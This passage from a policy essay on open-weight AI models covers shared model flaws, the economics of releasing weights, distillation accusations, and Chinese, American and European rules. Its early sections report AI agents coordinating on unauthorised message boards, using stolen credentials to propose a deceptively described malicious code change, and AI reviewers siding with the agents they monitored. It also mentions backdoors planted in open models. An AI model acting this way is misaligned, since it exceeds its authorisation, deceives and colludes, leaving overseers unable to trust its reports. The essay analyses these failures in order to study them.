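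These counts show that models share an ancestor, which is weaker evidence than a known defect that has spread through a family of models. Fine-tuning might remove an inherited flaw, leave it in place or add a new one. Casper and colleagues also warn about deliberate flaws. Open models often pass through many hands, and anyone along the way could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and would be difficult to trace.

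Systems can also share a flaw without being derived from the same model. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since May 2026, and people have reported similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Similar training methods may have produced this similar behaviour, in which case keeping weights closed does not guarantee that different companies' systems will have different flaws.

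Variety matters to the argument that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom considered a version in which different developers give their AIs different goals. In it, no AI could seize control alone, so they would compete to serve people, as companies compete for customers. He objected that this would require a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Without one, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought protection from whichever powerful alliance seemed likely to win. Interactions between AIs could also cause unintended failures, as interactions between simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010.

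If having many AIs did help, one developer could create several and make sure they were equally capable. They would probably be more alike than AIs from separate developers, but openness also makes separate developers' AIs more alike. Bostrom therefore couldn't say whether openness would increase variety overall.

The agents at OpenAI were nearly all copies of one model, and they did little to restrain one another. More than half of those on the message board joined the attack, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. This is good evidence against relying on identical copies to police each other, but weaker evidence about Bostrom's version, because these agents were all trying to pass the same test.

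The same problem affects people who use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, so one may approve another's errors and give people false confidence. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

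In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An open model from a different developer could have reviewed the transcripts on OpenAI's own computers, without sending them outside the company, though it might have missed the same deception.

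## Whether either regime can be sustained

Outsiders can examine open models near the frontier only while somebody keeps releasing new ones. A developer that gives its weights away must find another way to fund the next model, while one that keeps them private must stop rivals from copying what it sells. Governments can affect both by restricting what developers export, which chips they rent and how freely companies use foreign models.

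### Who pays for open models

A company that releases a model's weights can recover the cost of developing it by selling a complementary product, such as Nvidia's chips, or by taking customers from a rival. It can also charge for hosting the model, though it then competes with every other host.

Some developers accept a loss to become well known. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about China, describes Chinese developers as giving up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption. Adoption pays for the next model only if the developer later finds something to charge for, or if investors believe it will.

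Wide use of an open model doesn't guarantee income for its developer. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, but Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through American service providers. Those providers sell the computing time, so Alibaba's cloud business probably gains little. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built their Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. They can sell Composer 2 to programmers, and any share for Moonshot would depend on Kimi's licence or a separate deal.

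### When a developer opens or closes a model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask when an established developer would choose to be open if it cared only about profit. Their model has two periods:

1. The developer chooses a fee, w, and a level of openness, η, where 0 means closed.
2. Another company, the deployer, adapts the model into a product. It earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer w. Raising the product to quality Q costs it cQ²/(1 + η), where c sets how expensive adaptation is. Openness therefore makes adaptation cheaper, and people use the product in proportion to its quality.
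3. In the second period a new developer arrives with a cheap model. It has learned from the first developer's openness, so adapting its model costs less by the same factor, 1 + η.
4. The deployer has also learned how to work with the first developer's model, which cuts the cost of adapting that one by a factor of 1 + kQ. Xu and colleagues call this the data flywheel, and k measures its strength.

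If the deployer considers only its current profit, its best quality in the first period is:

Q = (θ − w)(1 + η) / 2c

More openness therefore means a better product, more use and more fee income now, but it also helps the newcomer. If both developers charge the same fee and are equally open in the second period, the deployer stays with the first developer only if kQ is at least η.

Suppose θ is 1, c is 0.5, the fee can be either 0.5 or 0.1, and η can't exceed 1. The developer's most profitable choices are then:

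| Strength of the flywheel (k) | Openness at first | Fee at first | Income in period 1 | Income in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0, because the deployer leaves |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.26, at the low fee |
| 3.5 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.1 | 0.18 | 3.65, at the high fee |

The developer with the weakest flywheel will lose the deployer as a customer anyway, so it opens up and takes what it can immediately. The developer with the strongest flywheel opens up to attract use, knowing that the deployer will find it hard to leave. Only a developer in between stays more closed, because a little secrecy is enough to keep the deployer.

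Laws that require openness can therefore backfire. In the example, a developer with a strong flywheel is already fully open, so a law would change nothing. But Xu and colleagues find cases in which such a developer, once forced to open completely, stops pursuing later gains and charges a high fee at once. The deployer then invests less, and users get a worse product. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap".

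Whether a developer opens its model also depends on how good the model is. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues' *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer earns a share of sales from a closed model and mainly reputation from an open one. The developer keeps a strong model closed because customers will pay for it as it is. Few will pay full price for a weak model, so the developer does better by opening it partly so that other companies can improve it. Qiu and colleagues point to Google, which releases weaker open models alongside its strong closed ones.

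Both papers treat openness as a single number, which hides the difference between publishing a method and publishing weights. They also leave out safety, so they can't be used to determine whether a developer closed a model because it had become valuable or dangerous.

### Four developers

Meta's record fits the second model fairly well, since the company kept Muse Spark and Muse Wonder closed while releasing the weights of other models, such as the smaller Muse Glimmer. Meta said it closed Muse Spark for safety reasons, and the order of events can't show whether money mattered too.

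Meta can afford to keep releasing open models. It takes in about $450,000 a minute from advertising, so 20 minutes of that revenue would cover the roughly $9 million of computing needed to train a model like Kimi K2.5. But Meta may not have a lasting reason to keep releasing them, since it would gain less from undercutting its rivals once it had caught up with them.

Nvidia's reason for funding open models doesn't weaken in this way, because a better open model gives people more reason to buy chips. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026. Its members, including Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab, pool research, data, testing and computing power to develop open frontier models. Of the sponsors considered here, Nvidia seems the most likely to keep paying,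 but the open sector would then rely on one chip maker's goodwill.

Mistral has tried an approach between open and closed. It withheld the weights of the first Mistral Large in 2024, but in 2025 Qiu and colleagues listed Mistral Large among models whose weights are public but whose licences restrict commercial use. Researchers can download such a model, and the developer can still charge businesses for it. That income depends on businesses obeying the licence, which large companies with lawyers are more likely to do than small ones abroad.

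Alibaba was one of the largest suppliers of open weights, but it unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect this decision and other companies' precautions to pressure from the Chinese government. However, Alibaba had offered Qwen3-Max only through an API well before the government proposed its new rules, so it probably had commercial reasons as well.

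Three of these four have at some point kept their best model closed and shared a weaker one. But when one company catches up and closes its models, a company further behind still needs attention, and releasing weights is a cheap way to get it. Open models a few months behind the frontier could continue for years this way, even if no single developer stays open. The supply would shrink if second-tier developers ran out of money or chips, or if they could no longer learn from the leaders.

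### Staff, theft and distillation

Proprietary developers lose some secrets whenever an employee leaves, because a contract can stop people from taking files but not from remembering which experiments failed. Yao Shunyu, who used to work for OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Ding and Anderson don't suggest that he took anything confidential, but his general experience of how a leading laboratory works would still be valuable to a competitor.

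Thieves who stole a model's weights would have the finished model. The most prominent accusations in 2026 concerned distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which is slower and less complete but doesn't require a break-in. Kimi K3's price, reported as 40% lower than that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, implies that Opus 4.8 costs about $25 per million tokens of output. At that rate, a million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about $25,000. Price alone won't deter copiers, so a developer has to identify them among its ordinary customers.

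American officials and companies made the following accusations, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) and Hindustan Times report them:

| Who | Accusation | What supports it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser (April) | China steals American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale" | An official's statement, which the State Department then promoted abroad |
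| Anthropic (September) | Several Chinese developers, including Zhipu (Z.AI) and Moonshot, tried to distil its models | Anthropic's own detection and attribution |
| OpenAI | Somebody tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and part of the activity came from people associated with Moonshot | OpenAI's own detection and attribution |
| FBI | Alibaba copied Anthropic's technology | An accusation by investigators, not a court's finding |

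Moonshot said that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denied that the gains came from distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies guilty of distilling American models. By November the government had taken no punitive action.

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI identified the users correctly, that would show only that somebody collected the answers, not that a Chinese company trained a model on them or that this training explains how good the model is. Checking would require both the American company's account records and the Chinese company's training data, and no independent investigator has had access to both. The accusations that Chinese companies tried to do this are fairly credible, since the American companies can see their own traffic, but nobody has verified how much the answers contributed to Chinese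 models.

Developers have begun to protect their models against copying. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that companies now obscure their models' chains of thought, which are especially useful to copy. Hiding the reasoning is bad for safety, because outside researchers can't see it either. The article suggests that Chinese models, recently three to six months behind the frontier, could fall nine months behind.

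If the gap does widen, the reason may be limits on computing power rather than defences against distillation. On November 19 a US Commerce Department rule took effect that covers overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators already doing so must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was expected in November but is late, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly slow the updates between major models, whereas limits on computing hold back the major models.

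A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. If each release were four months behind the frontier on the day it appeared, Moonshot's newest model would be seven months behind on average with releases six months apart, and ten months behind with releases a year apart.

Closed developers need only stay far enough ahead that customers will pay for the newest model, as they did in 2026 despite the leaks. If followers depend on copying, better defences against it would strengthen the closed developers and weaken the main suppliers of open weights.

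### China's draft export rules

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, many observers expected the Chinese government to stop its companies from publishing weights. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping instead called for encouraging open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading too much into that statement, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and the government insists on both.

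On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal shows how the government might combine the two regimes. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would require a licence.

The prohibited group includes AI that generates and disguises malicious code for attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what the state classes as "core data". For open weights, the most important restricted item is the core technology of large models. It includes the weights, source code and architecture, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a model falls under it if it meets any of three conditions:

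1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights).
3. It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, according to ChinaTalk. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, exceeded the second threshold, and others should follow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The third condition is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name who compiles the rankings, and they could cover safety, training efficiency or worldwide use as well as overall performance, so a modest but popular model might qualify.

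What a company may do with a model above these thresholds depends on how the technology would leave China:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | No control |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Licence, which the ministry says will be automatic |
| Uses weights that are already public | No control |
| Installs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
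| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The draft is thus strictest on private transfers. A company that gives its weights to one foreign customer may face a fuller review than one that publishes them. This makes sense as industrial policy, since a private sale could give a rival an advantage while publication attracts users. It makes less sense as protection against misuse, because criminals can also obtain published weights. The separate ban on AI for attacking critical systems is meant to address this danger, but officials may struggle to distinguish such AI from defensive tools.

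The effect of the licence requirement depends largely on whether approval is really automatic. A ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times said exports could proceed upon registration. Shivam cites Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said it was unclear how this would work in practice. Even if officials grant licences automatically now, the requirement gives them a way to refuse later.

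The ministries started collecting information before the rules were final. Since October 16, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or come under foreign control. This includes exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government is gathering data on what to license. It also thinks the foreign-control condition is a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

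Registration hasn't stopped releases. On October 22, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is the government's own example, and a week is too short to show how officials would treat a more sensitive model.

The public consultation closed on November 15. Five days later, Akin wrote that the list of controlled technologies and the activities companies must register were both still unsettled. On December 3, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still described the changes as proposed. Companies have already begun to adjust. Besides Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1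 Pro. ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers a reason to publish quickly, because anything they publish before the rules take effect will already be public.

### American rules

The American and Chinese governments take nearly opposite approaches to controlling AI models. China's draft would control the transfer of weights but not hosted access. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restricted hosted access, although the weights never left the company.

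It is unclear whether American law allows this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers the department's best argument, that users can distil a model by questioning it, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology. But under the export regulations, theoretical or potential access is not a release. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't readily read. Model weights resemble object code more than a readable design.

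American controls have usually not covered published weights. A January 2025 rule on exporting model weights applied only to closed models, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts, and the government withdrew it that May. In August 2026, three people familiar with the new voluntary review of advanced models said it would not apply to open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The review was to focus on the strongest American models, which open models did not yet match.

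That reason will hold only while the gap lasts. The exemption also gives developers an incentive to release weights, though a weak one because the review is voluntary. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a developer's duty to reduce risk should not depend on its separate business decision about whether to release weights.

The administration has also considered discouraging companies from using Chinese models. Under a plan that three unnamed people described to Reuters in November, companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they use one. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support. Two House committee chairmen, who are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, have sent letters to Airbnb, Cursor's maker and the delivery company DoorDash. Disclosure might embarrass some companies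 into switching. It would not deter people who want a model for criminal purposes, and it could mislead customers about privacy, since a Chinese model running on an American server need not send data to China.

Governments can do little about weights that are already public. Just Security published an argument that limits on who gets open models would have gaps, and that it is better to decide how to release each model based on its risks. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is computing power, since limits on chips can delay the next open model and may be delaying GLM-5.5.

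A law that required American developers to get permission before publishing weights would raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask the government before they publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less easily to weights, which nobody can read, although researchers do publish weights so that others can study them.

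Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless of the answer. The Supreme Court described such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected and a court to decide promptly. A similar rule for weights would prevent officials from blocking a release by not answering. It would also force them to decide quickly, which could be difficult if testing for dangerous capabilities takes months.

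### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act favours openness by reducing paperwork. According to Qiu and colleagues, it exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation requirements unless the developer makes money from them. The exemption also excludes models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese models already exceed that threshold.

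An exemption for open models changes a developer's decision only if it saves more than the developer would earn by keeping the model closed. If complying with the rules costs €5 million and keeping the model closed brings in an extra €50 million, the developer will keep it closed and comply. If keeping it closed would bring in only an extra €2 million, the developer will open it. The exemption is therefore most likely to affect models that few people would pay for.

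The condition about making money also favours some sponsors over others. A public laboratory such as the one behind Apertus can meet it easily, and a company that earns its income from advertising or chips may too. A small company that hopes to support itself by selling services around its own open model may not qualify, though such developers are the least able to handle the paperwork.
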